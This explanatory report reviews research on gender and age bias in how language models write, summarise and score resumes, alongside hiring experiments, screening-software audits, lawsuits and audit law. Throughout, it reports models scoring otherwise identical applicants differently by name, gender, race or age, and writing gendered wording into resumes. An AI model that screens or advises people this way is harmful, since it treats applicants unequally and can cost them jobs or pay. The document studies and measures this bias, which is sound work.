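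For every family of models, the classifier reliably distinguished resumes written for women from those written for men, even without openly gendered words. It used differences in how often the resumes contained one gender-neutral term rather than another with the same meaning. In an invented English parallel, a model would write "colleagues" slightly more often for women and "staff" slightly more often for men. Traces of whether the name was German or Turkish were much weaker.

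Removing the name after a model has written the resume may therefore leave traces of gender in the text. A screening system could in principle pick up these traces, but Leininger and colleagues trained their classifier specifically to find them. A system that scores applicants isn't trained to do this, and its scores might not depend on which of two synonyms a resume uses. The result shows that information about gender remains in the text, but it doesn't show whether that information changes who gets hired.

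The method would also suit a study of age. Researchers could use the same profile to generate resumes for people aged 35 and 60, delete every date, and test whether a classifier could still distinguish the two groups. If it could, leaving graduation dates off a resume would hide an applicant's age less well than applicants hope.

### Summarising a complete career

When language models summarise a resume with a complete career history, the facts they report hardly change with the applicant's name. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, built over a thousand resumes from realistic job histories and official US descriptions of the work. They gave each resume eight versions of an applicant's name, for women and men from four racial groups, and asked four models to summarise it for a matching vacancy, which produced nearly a million summaries.

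Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to state facts from the resume, and the fourth had to assess how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to use neutral pronouns and almost never repeated the name, so a later reader usually would not know the applicant's gender.

The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name. The summaries' average length differed by less than one word between groups, and their average positivity by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fourth sentence varied more, mainly in a small number of extreme cases. For example, one Llama summary credited an applicant for chief executive with the ability to direct staff, and another version credited the applicant with managing staff. This small change moved the sentence from 0.08 to 0.90 on an automatic scale of agency.

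Models can also word a summary differently when run twice with the same name, so Nghiem and colleagues ran every version twice and counted a change as large only if it exceeded 95% of the changes between these repeats. Large changes were clearly more common after a change of name than between repeats in the three open models, but about equally common in GPT-4o mini.

In the *Nature* study, the same model, GPT-4o mini, gave women later birth dates when it had to invent them. When the resume supplied the career, however, changing the name had little effect on the model's assessments. The tasks and prompts differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that gender matters less when the model has a complete work history.

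The unusual wordings affected later scores. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on either the original resume or a summary by Gemma, the model whose assessments varied most. The scores for the eight names differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases when GPT-4o mini read the original resumes, 14.0% when it read only the fourth sentence of the summary, and 5.9% when it read the full summary. Including the facts in the first three sentences therefore removed most of the extra variation.

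The variation did not consistently favour any group. An applicant might score two points higher as a woman for one job and two points lower for another. Comparing the average scores of women and men would miss this, even though each affected applicant had been treated differently because of a name. Much of the effect reflects general instability, since 72% to 88% of the cases with a large change after a name swap also had a large change when the model ran again with the same name.

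The summaries can't show whether age matters, because every version of a resume had the same dates. But swapping the name was more likely to cause a large change in the summary when the resume listed more jobs. Each additional standard deviation in the number of jobs raised the odds of a large change by 17% to 58%, depending on the model and the measure. Older people have usually held more jobs, so their summaries may be less stable. However, longer resumes lowered the odds in most cases. Changing the dates while keeping the jobs the same would show whether age affects the assessment.

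## How models score resumes that differ in age and experience

When GPT-4o mini scored the resumes it had written, older applicants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score across 39,560 resumes. Some of that correlation could come from the mix of jobs, since the model may invent older applicants for senior posts and also give those resumes higher scores. To account for this, Guilbeault and colleagues compared resumes for the same occupation and name. Each extra year of age was then associated with a score 0.04 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100.

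### Four hundredths of a point a year

A further regression let the effect of age differ between women and men. Each year of age added 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 0.8 points more over 20 years. If the average slope is 0.04 points per year and women and men are about equally common, the slopes are about 0.02 for women and 0.06 for men. A man of 60 would then score 1.2 points more than a man of 40, and a woman of 60 would score 0.4 points more than a woman of 40.

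Young women scored higher than young men, but older men scored highest of all. Men and women scored equally at an age somewhere in between. Women led by 0.4 points ten years below that age, and men led by the same amount ten years above it. An average over all ages could hide both gaps. Guilbeault and colleagues note that young men may be at a disadvantage too.

The difference in how steeply scores rise with age for women and men is more reliable than the exact scores estimated at any given age. The regression controls for names, so it can't estimate a separate gender gap. But ages vary among the resumes written for each name, so it can still compare the two slopes.

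Given these slopes, the age gap in the model's resumes would have little effect on its scores. The model wrote women as 1.6 years younger than men. At the women's slope of 0.04 points a year, that would lower a woman's score by 0.06 points out of 100, and even the steeper slope for men would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. So the study's two main findings about resumes, that the model writes women as younger and that it scores older men highest, are only weakly connected. The age effect becomes noticeable only between applicants who are decades apart.

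### Paths from gender to a score

The regression can't separate the two routes by which a name can reach the score:

```
gender  ───────────────────────────────►  score    (direct)
gender  ──►  age, experience, wording  ──►  score    (mediated)
```

Two effects could explain why age raises men's scores more than women's, and both may be present. The model may have scored the same long career higher under a man's name, which would be a direct effect. It may also have written resumes that made a 60-year-old man a director and a 60-year-old woman an office manager, in which case a judge who ignored gender would still prefer the man's resume. Controlling for years of experience would remove only part of the second effect, since job titles and wording would still differ.

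A path-specific effect is the part of a total effect that runs along one route through a causal diagram. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) divide the mediated route into one through qualifications, measured by education and years of experience, and one through proxies. The proxies are the applicant's name and home state, which carry information about group membership but little about ability. This division follows US employment law, under which an employer may be able to defend a gap that arises from job-related criteria but not one that arises from proxies.

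Write Y(g, q, p) for the average score of applicants of gender g, with the qualifications typical of gender q and the proxies typical of gender p. Comparing men (m) with women (w), the effects are:

total = Y(m, m, m) − Y(w, w, w)

direct = Y(m, w, w) − Y(w, w, w)

mediated = Y(m, m, m) − Y(m, w, w)

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total. Some invented averages show how the calculation works:

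| Gender | Qualifications | Name and state | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Women's | Women's | 85 |
| Man | Women's | Women's | 80 |
| Man | Men's | Women's | 83 |
| Man | Women's | Men's | 81 |
| Man | Men's | Men's | 85 |

The total effect is zero because women and men both average 85, but the direct effect of being a man is −5 and the mediated effect is +5. An auditor who compared only average scores would not see that the model favours women by five points when everything else is equal.

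Yu and colleagues also split the five mediated points between qualifications and proxies. Men's qualifications add 3 points when paired with women's names and states (83 − 80) and 4 points when paired with men's (85 − 81), so they average the two and attribute 3.5 points to qualifications. The same procedure attributes the other 1.5 points to proxies.

### Estimating the paths in PopResume

Audits that attach invented names to existing resumes break the usual links between gender, education and experience, so they can't measure how gender affects scores through education and experience. Yu and colleagues tried to preserve these links by drawing workers' gender, race, age, state and education from a US census survey and estimating their years of experience from a long-running household survey. They added first names and surnames from official records, then used fixed rules to turn each profile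 into a resume. The dataset has 60,884 resumes for five occupations, and models scored each one from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description.

Some of the averages in the formulas describe people who don't exist, such as men with women's qualifications and women's names. The researchers estimate these averages by combining two statistical models. The first predicts the score from everything in the profile, and they average its predictions over the qualifications that women have. The second estimates how likely a profile is to be a man's or a woman's, so that men whose profiles resemble women's can count for more. Using both limits the error if one model is somewhat wrong. The researchers fit both models on four-fifths of the resumes, calculate the effects on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once.

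The audit tested four text models and four vision-language models for effects of gender and race, across 120 combinations of model, occupation, resume format and group. In 53 combinations, both qualifications and proxies mediated part of the effect. In only six, the direct and mediated effects cancelled each other out, as in the invented table.

Of the 80 combinations in which the resume had no photo and did not state the applicant's gender or race, 49 still showed a direct effect. This most striking result is harder to accept. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer the group from names or other details and then use it. But a model that infers gender from a name is responding to the name, which belongs to the proxy route. If the name were held fixed, a model reading the text would have almost no way to distinguish women from men.

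How the effects were measured probably explains much of this. To keep the estimates stable, the team merged variables with many categories into broader groups. If those variables included first names, any difference between women's and men's names within a group would show up as a direct effect. First names also nearly determine gender, so the data contain hardly any men with names like Jennifer to show how such men would score. This makes the direct effect hard to separate from the effect through proxies, although the total effect doesn't depend on separating them. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models with a known, deliberately added bias, which they suggest as future work.

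In the *Nature* experiment, the model was given a name and generated an age to go with it, so gender could affect the score through age. PopResume instead treats age as a background fact about a worker, and the analysis adjusts for it before comparing women with men. The applicants are all between 18 and 44, so the dataset can't show how models score older women.

Profile photos changed the scores of some applicants. An image generator made each portrait from the applicant's age, race and gender, always with formal clothes and a white background. The vision-language models scored an image of the resume with and without the portrait. The direct effect was noticeably larger with the photo in 8 of 20 pairs. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to photos making gender or race easier to see, but photos can also introduce other differences. The researchers acknowledge that hairstyles and glasses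 varied, and apparent age may have varied too, since image generators tend to make women look younger than men.

### Separating the writing from the scoring

Unlike the *Nature* study, *Automating inequality?* (*PNAS*, November 2026) had models write resumes for women and men, then tested separately how the writing and the gender label affected the score. Elass (2024) had registered the project for a team at Bocconi University two and a half years earlier, as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (AEARCTR-0013538). Under that plan, a model would be told that the job seeker was a woman, told that the job seeker was a man, or not told the person's gender.

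The final experiment used 98 US occupations and six models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 resumes, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. According to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, the resumes for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

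Women's resumes scored about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the gap was close to zero. In a simulated first screening for the occupations with the fewest women, a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

Gender affected the scores through both routes in the causal diagram. The direct effect was that models scored the same resume differently when the researchers changed only the gender label. The mediated effect came from the different wording that models had chosen when writing resumes for women and men. In a male-dominated job, a woman could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model writes her resume and when a model scores it.

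Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, calls the models a mirror of the labour market in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). They penalise women in jobs where women are the minority and men in jobs where men are. He thinks this explains why earlier audits disagreed. It probably explains part of the disagreement, since an audit of engineering jobs and an audit of nursing jobs could find opposite biases in the same model. But the comparison to a mirror describes the pattern and doesn't establish its cause, because the researchers did not alter any training data and male-dominated jobs differ from others in more than their share of women.

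The near-zero average also differs from the project's early results. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, a December 2024 seminar abstract by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, reported that models discriminated against women, and more so when they both wrote and screened the resumes. Newer models are one likely reason, since GPT 5.4 and most of the others did not exist then, but design changes could also have contributed.

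The public part of the registration names two main outcomes, gender differences in the resumes and in screening rates, but does not mention splitting the results by the share of women in a job. Researchers who try many splits will sometimes find a pattern by luck. That is less of a concern here because the 2024 abstract already described the effects as strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, so the half of the pattern involving those occupations has now appeared in two rounds of the project.

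### From a score gap to a pass rate

Whether a score gap as small as 2.7% matters depends on where the employer sets the cutoff and how widely the scores are spread.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that women's and men's scores both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the average for women is 0.12 standard deviations lower. The employer keeps everyone above the men's median, so half of the men pass. To pass, a woman has to be at least 0.12 standard deviations above the women's average. The share of women who manage this is

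1 − Φ(0.12) = 1 − 0.548 = 45.2%

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point. The gap is 50 − 45.2, or 4.8 percentage points, the same as in the simulated screening. That doesn't mean the study's scores had this distribution, since other combinations of gap and cut-off would give 4.8 points as well.

A stricter cut-off makes the gap in points smaller but a woman's relative chances worse:

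| Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap in points | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.2% | 4.8 | 10% lower |
| 10% | 8.1% | 1.9 | 19% lower |
| 1% | 0.72% | 0.28 | 28% lower |

The spread of scores matters just as much. If men average 80 points, 2.7% is about 2.2 points, which equals 0.12 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is 18 points. If it were 5 points, the same 2.2 points would produce a gap of about 17 percentage points at the median.

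Model scores can fall within a narrow range. In the *Nature* study, the fitted scores for women and men of all ages lay roughly between 94 and 98. If the standard deviation were 3 points (an invented figure), the 0.8 points that a man gains from being 20 years older would change the pass rate by about 10 percentage points when the cut-off is at the median. So a fraction of a point can matter to an employer who ranks applicants and takes the top half, but not to one who interviews everyone above 80. Scores also tend to be round numbers that many applicants share, so moving the cut-off by one point can admit or exclude a large group.

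### More detail and different instructions

The Bocconi team also tried to reduce the bias by giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience. The resumes for women and men became more alike, which fits the idea that a model relies on stereotypes when it has to invent a career. But the bias in scoring persisted.

This result counts against the explanation that the models use gender to guess at missing qualifications. Phelps's formula predicts that the added information would shrink the gap, since education and experience are what an employer would most want to infer. The models could still be guessing at something the resume left out, such as whether the person would stay in the job. But missing career facts seem a poor explanation for the scoring gap, so employers probably wouldn't reduce it much by asking applicants for fuller resumes.

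Instructions did not work well either. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. In a job where women had been 2.7% behind, this turns the penalty into an advantage more than seven times as large, and in a female-dominated job it adds to women's existing advantage. On the invented scale above, where 2.7% is 0.12 standard deviations, a 20% advantage would be 0.89 standard deviations, and about 81% of women would pass a cut-off that half of the men pass.

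Carrasco Farré finds these results important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias. He argues that auditors should check each occupation separately, because a system that treats women and men unequally in most of the jobs it screens for would pass a test based on averages. The experiments used English-language resumes and the US labour market, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, and did not follow real applicants to a job offer.

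### Suggested salaries

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the six models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference was about $186, or 3.7%. Carrasco Farré notes that these gaps are far smaller than the real pay gap. They could still affect it, because a woman who treats the recommended figure as objective may ask for less in an interview.

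The result depends partly on how the model learns the applicant's gender. When the researchers signalled gender with a name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with wide pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more for women. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four models with 80,000 requests for salary advice that signalled gender only through names, and all four recommended higher targets for men. The standardized differences ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across models.

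The same paper also varied age. In 6,000 requests that stated the candidate's gender, men received the higher salary recommendation in all six combinations of occupation and age. Men's advantage in salary advice therefore appeared at every age tested, unlike their advantage in the *Nature* scores, where young women outscored young men. But gendered ageism in pay would also require the gap to widen with age.

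## Age and gender in real hiring by employers and screening software

Employers treated older applicants worse than younger ones long before they used language models. The correspondence experiment most directly relevant to gendered ageism is *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019), by the economists Neumark, Burn and Button. They sent more than 40,000 fictitious applications to over 13,000 job openings in 12 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old, and the oldest were closer to retirement than the oldest applicants in earlier experiments. Women applied for administrative and retail sales jobs, and men for retail sales, security and janitorial jobs.

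| Applicants | Callback rate at about 30 | Callback rate at about 65 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, administrative jobs | 14.4% | 7.6% | 47% |
| Women, retail sales | 28.7% | 18.4% | 36% |
| Men, retail sales | 20.9% | 14.7% | 30% |

In security and janitorial work, the oldest men also heard back less often than the youngest, but the evidence was less clear.

Men and women can be compared directly only in retail sales, where callbacks fell with age by 36% for women and 30% for men, a modest difference. The gap looks larger in percentage points (10.3 against 6.2), partly because young women started from a higher callback rate. At 65, women still heard back more often than men. The 47% drop in administrative jobs is the strongest evidence of discrimination against older women, but the experiment included no male applicants for those jobs, and employers might have turned older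 men down just as often.

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o mini also scored young women above young men and favoured older men over older women. But its scores rose slightly with age, whereas callbacks from employers fell.

### The missing years on an older applicant's resume

Age is harder to vary on a resume than gender, because a typical 64-year-old has a longer work history than a 30-year-old. If both started work at 22 and both list eight years in shops, the older applicant's resume leaves 34 years unexplained. If the older applicant lists all 42 years, the two are no longer equally qualified.

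Matched histories measure the direct effect of age, plus the effect of whatever employers infer from the older applicants' missing years, so they may exaggerate discrimination. Full histories measure the total effect of age, including the effect of extra experience. This is closer to what most older applicants face, but it can hide discrimination, because the extra experience may make up for an employer's reluctance to hire someone old.

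Correspondence experiments usually signal age through a birth date or work experience, according to IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*. If experience is the only signal, the design cannot separate the effect of age from that of experience. Neumark, Burn and Button gave some fictitious older applicants short work histories like those of young applicants, and gave others histories that fitted their age. Some of the older applicants had also moved to a less demanding job late in their careers, as many real workers do.

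A less obvious problem concerns what a resume leaves out. People's skills and health may differ more at 65 than at 30, and an employer looking for someone exceptional may prefer the group with the wider spread. If employers call back anyone whose quality seems to exceed a bar *c*, a group's callback rate is

1 − Φ((*c* − *m*) / σ)

where *m* is the average quality of people with that resume, σ is the spread of everything the resume doesn't show, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. Take a bar of 1 and an average of 0 for both groups. With a spread of 1 for the young and 1.25 for the old (invented values), an unprejudiced employer calls back 15.9% of the young and 21.2% of the old. If the employer also marks every older applicant down by 0.25, both rates are 15.9%, and the experiment finds no discrimination although there is some. With a bar below the average, the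 wider spread would instead make older applicants look worse treated than they are.

Neumark, Burn and Button corrected for this by adding skills to some resumes. If a skill is worth the same at any age, it should change the callback rate less in the group with the wider spread, so the researchers can estimate the spread from the size of the response. That assumption may fail because computer skills, for instance, could reassure an employer more about a 65-year-old than about a 30-year-old.

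Correcting for both problems considerably weakened the evidence of discrimination against older men, but the evidence of discrimination against older women remained, especially near retirement age. The difference between the sexes therefore depends partly on these corrections, since the raw callback rates in retail sales were clearly lower for older men than for younger men too.

### Averages across experiments

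*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pooled nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. Older applicants were on average 34% less likely than younger ones to get a positive response, and in Europe they got about half as many positive responses. Lippens and colleagues conclude that the age penalty is at least as severe as the one for race or ethnicity. They found no clear sign that the age penalty had changed in recent years.

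Stewart-Williams points out in *Who Gets the Callback?* that the same meta-analysis found a slight advantage for women. This doesn't rule out an extra penalty for older women. Suppose employers call back 24% of young women, 20% of young men and 14% of older applicants of either sex. With equal numbers in each group, women's overall callback rate is 2 percentage points higher than men's, and older applicants are 36% less likely than young ones to be called back. But the rate falls with age by 10 points for women and 6 for men, a difference that separate averages for age and gender don't show.

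The pooled figures come from a random-effects model, which assumes that discrimination really does differ between experiments and estimates its average. The model weights each experiment by

1 / (sampling variance + variance between experiments)

If one experiment has a sampling variance of 0.001, another has 0.01, and the variance between experiments is 0.04 (again invented), their weights are about 24 and 20. The first experiment is ten times as precise but counts only slightly more. The average therefore describes a typical experiment, which may be quite unlike a typical job application.

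### Differences between large employers

The age penalty was much smaller in an experiment published after that period. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies between 2019 and 2021. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send eight applications to each job. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Applicants over 40 heard back 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones, a relative drop of about 2.5%.

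The applicants' ages may be part of the explanation. Kline and colleagues drew ages evenly from 22 to 58, so they compared people of about 30 with people of about 49. None of their applicants was as old as the oldest group in Neumark, Burn and Button's experiment. They also chose first names typical of people born between 1974 and 1979, whatever the applicant's stated age. Giving a 22-year-old the name of someone in their forties could have made the age contrast slightly less clear, although the graduation date still indicated the applicant's age.

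Every applicant had two or three previous jobs, assigned independently of age, so a 58-year-old listed no more jobs than a 25-year-old and had more years missing from their work history. If employers held missing years against people, the age penalty should have been larger, so the missing years can't explain why it was so small. In entry-level hiring at these companies, a short work history seems to have hurt older applicants little.

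The age penalty also varied across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points after adjustment for sampling error. If the penalties followed a normal distribution, about three companies in ten would have favoured applicants over 40.

Women and men heard back equally often on average, but the gender gap varied more across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Under the same assumption, about 7% of companies would favour men by more than 4 points, and another 7% would favour women by as much. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly 60% of the contacts lost to gender discrimination. Industry explained about half of the variation between companies. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men.

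Identifying which companies discriminated was much harder. When Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of false accusations to 5%, they could name only one company, a clothing retailer, that discriminated against men, and none that discriminated against women. A thousand applications per company can be enough to show that companies differ, but too few to tell which ones discriminate.

The gaps varied little between the companies that provided the firms' hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably didn't cause the differences between employers. The experiment ended before ChatGPT existed, so its results can't reflect language models.

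### Interviews and job offers

Correspondence experiments stop at the callback because a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview, so they miss discrimination that happens later. The Register (2020) reported on another paper by Neumark, which compared paper applications made in person with an online procedure that concealed age until the interview. Older applicants who applied online got interviews at least as often as younger ones. But about 30% of the younger interviewees received an offer, and the rate for older interviewees was 40% lower, or about 18%.

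Overall, 10% of younger online applicants received an offer, and older ones were 46% less likely to receive one. (Equal interview rates would imply a gap of 40%, so the published figures don't fit together exactly, perhaps because they come from separate regressions.) Concealing age at the first stage seems to have moved the discrimination to the interview instead of removing it, so an experiment that counted only callbacks would have missed it.

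### Hiring by online games

Evidence from software that employers actually use is rarer because vendors seldom release their data. The largest study so far, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records from the vendor pymetrics. They cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

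Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as processing speed, risk-taking and altruism. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. An employer is unlikely to look further at the rest, since the average position attracts about 2,400 applications.

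Web images and text have no obvious part in this process. A skew in who gets recommended would more likely come from who already holds the job. If a bank's current analysts are mostly young and young people play the games faster, the model could learn to score faster players higher, and so favor younger applicants without receiving their ages. Age bias in hiring software therefore doesn't have to start with the internet. Nobody has shown that pymetrics's software favored younger applicants in this way, and Bommasani and colleagues report no results by age.

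The study measures adverse impact as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) does, by comparing selection rates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Such a ratio can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The ratio also differs from what a correspondence experiment measures, because real applicants from different groups may differ in other ways too.

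### Why the pooled audit passed

Bommasani and colleagues found no adverse impact when they pooled all applications, as researchers at pymetrics had earlier. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when they analysed each position separately, 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

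Pooling results across jobs can make opposite gaps cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The same could happen with age. If a tool recommends 60% of younger and 40% of older applicants for finance jobs, and the reverse for an equal number of warehouse jobs, both groups average 50%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is then 0.67 for each job but 1 when the jobs are pooled.

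The count of 82 positions is fairly cautious. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, they would have counted 136. About 60% of all applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers also excluded every position with fewer than 30 applicants who had.

Stanford HAI also writes that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study doesn't show an increase because it doesn't measure how the same employers would have chosen without the software. Human recruiters might have been more biased.

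The pooled selection rates were almost equal, at 55.1% for women and 55.7% for men. Adverse impact was also rare in individual positions, with 17 (1.75% of those tested) showing it against women and one against men. These results are reassuring about women as a group, but they don't show how the software treated older women, who may have been a small share of the women who applied.

An audit of age and gender together would need many applicants. Suppose the software recommends 58% of a position's 1,000 male applicants under 40 but only 46% of its 30 female applicants over 50. The impact ratio is 0.79, which is below four-fifths, but the test statistic is 1.31, short of the 1.96 needed for significance, so the position passes. The same gap would be significant with about 70 older women. Splitting applicants into more groups also tends to raise the highest selection rate by chance, which lowers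 the other groups' ratios. This may partly explain why 44% of Black women's applications, compared with 26% of all Black applicants' applications, went to positions with adverse impact against their group.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor

Applicants screened by the same vendor at several employers may also get the same result each time. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is also more than expected by chance. Pymetrics contributes to this by storing an applicant's game results and reusing them for 330 days.

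Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the Kline experiment, in which repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. They suggest that dependence on a single vendor explains the difference. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be similarly qualified. Real applicants vary, and a poorly qualified one would be rejected more often even by employers using different software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge having no independent measure of applicants' quality.

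Still, an older woman could find bias harder to avoid if many employers bought screening software from the same vendor. The companies in the Kline experiment differed in whom they favoured, so an applicant whom one company treated unfairly had a good chance of fairer treatment at the next. Applying elsewhere would help much less if many employers used models with the same bias.

### Age limits that differed by sex

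In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the US because of their age. According to the complaint, one of them reapplied with a more recent birth date but otherwise identical details and was offered an interview.

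The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. If they were true, this was a plain case of gendered ageism, since the software would have rejected a woman of 57 and considered a man of the same age. The bias would have come from whoever set a lower age limit for women, not from learned associations, because a fixed age limit requires no machine learning.

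### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many more employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the human resources company Workday in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him more than 100 times. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Workday denies that its software discriminates.

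No court has decided whether Workday's screening software discriminates. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers and so falls under the same federal laws as they do. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together, again without ruling on its merits.

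In June 2026, Dunham reported that the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law. In August, The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) still described discrimination by the software as a claim. The age claim covers both women and men, so a victory for the applicants wouldn't necessarily show that older women fared worse than older men.

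The case could make vendors share responsibility for biased screening. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told Dunham that, for now, "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". Employers therefore have a reason to ask what a vendor's audit measured.

### What the law requires auditors to check

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age. The federal guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule don't cover age either, because the US prohibits age discrimination under a separate law from the one that covers sex and race.

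Software with the limits alleged against iTutorGroup could therefore pass the audit even though it rejects every woman over 55. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants below its age limits and nobody above them, and that 10% of the women and 5% of the men are above them. It recommends 54% of women and 57% of men overall, so the impact ratio is 0.95 and the audit would show almost no problem.

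According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance also appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers. Such merging hid the pymetrics gaps. The researchers add that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The Act sets no impact ratio, but it requires providers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, including discrimination by age and sex. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment, reported by The National Law Review (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems.

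## Model audits with identical qualifications

An employer would notice the same resume under two names, but a language model keeps no memory between requests, so an auditor can give it the same resume many times and change only the name. Each resume is compared with copies of itself, so differences in quality between applicants don't affect the comparison.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, published in June 2026 by three finance researchers in Hong Kong, used this method. The researchers created pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. Each pair consisted of a man and a woman with the same education, job history and age. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. Each of the 13 models judged 48,048 pairs.

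GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. In all the other pairs the name made no difference, so the gap is

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92%

or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. If gender had no effect, the 2,577 split decisions should divide about evenly, and chance practically never produces a division this uneven. But the name also left about 95% of the decisions unchanged.

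No other model clearly favoured men. Ten of the twelve newer ones favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, though the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no detectable gap. A null result can also come from a test that is too insensitive to detect bias, and *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, criticises earlier studies for rarely checking for this. The method used here found gaps in eleven other models, which makes the two null results more believable.

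*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first described a still larger audit, and the team's VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), summarises the final results. The researchers generated about 361,000 fictitious resumes and had five models score them from 0 to 100. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random rather than copying each resume, so the women's resumes were as good as the men's on average. All five models scored women higher, with a gap of about 0.45 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

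That average combines results that differ greatly by race. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored white women 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Women's advantage over men of the same race was therefore 0.22 points for white applicants and 0.68 for Black applicants. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to advance than white men, Black women 1.7 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

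Smaller audits also found that models tended to favour women. These include *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) and the Japanese audit in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*.

### Choosing between two applicants

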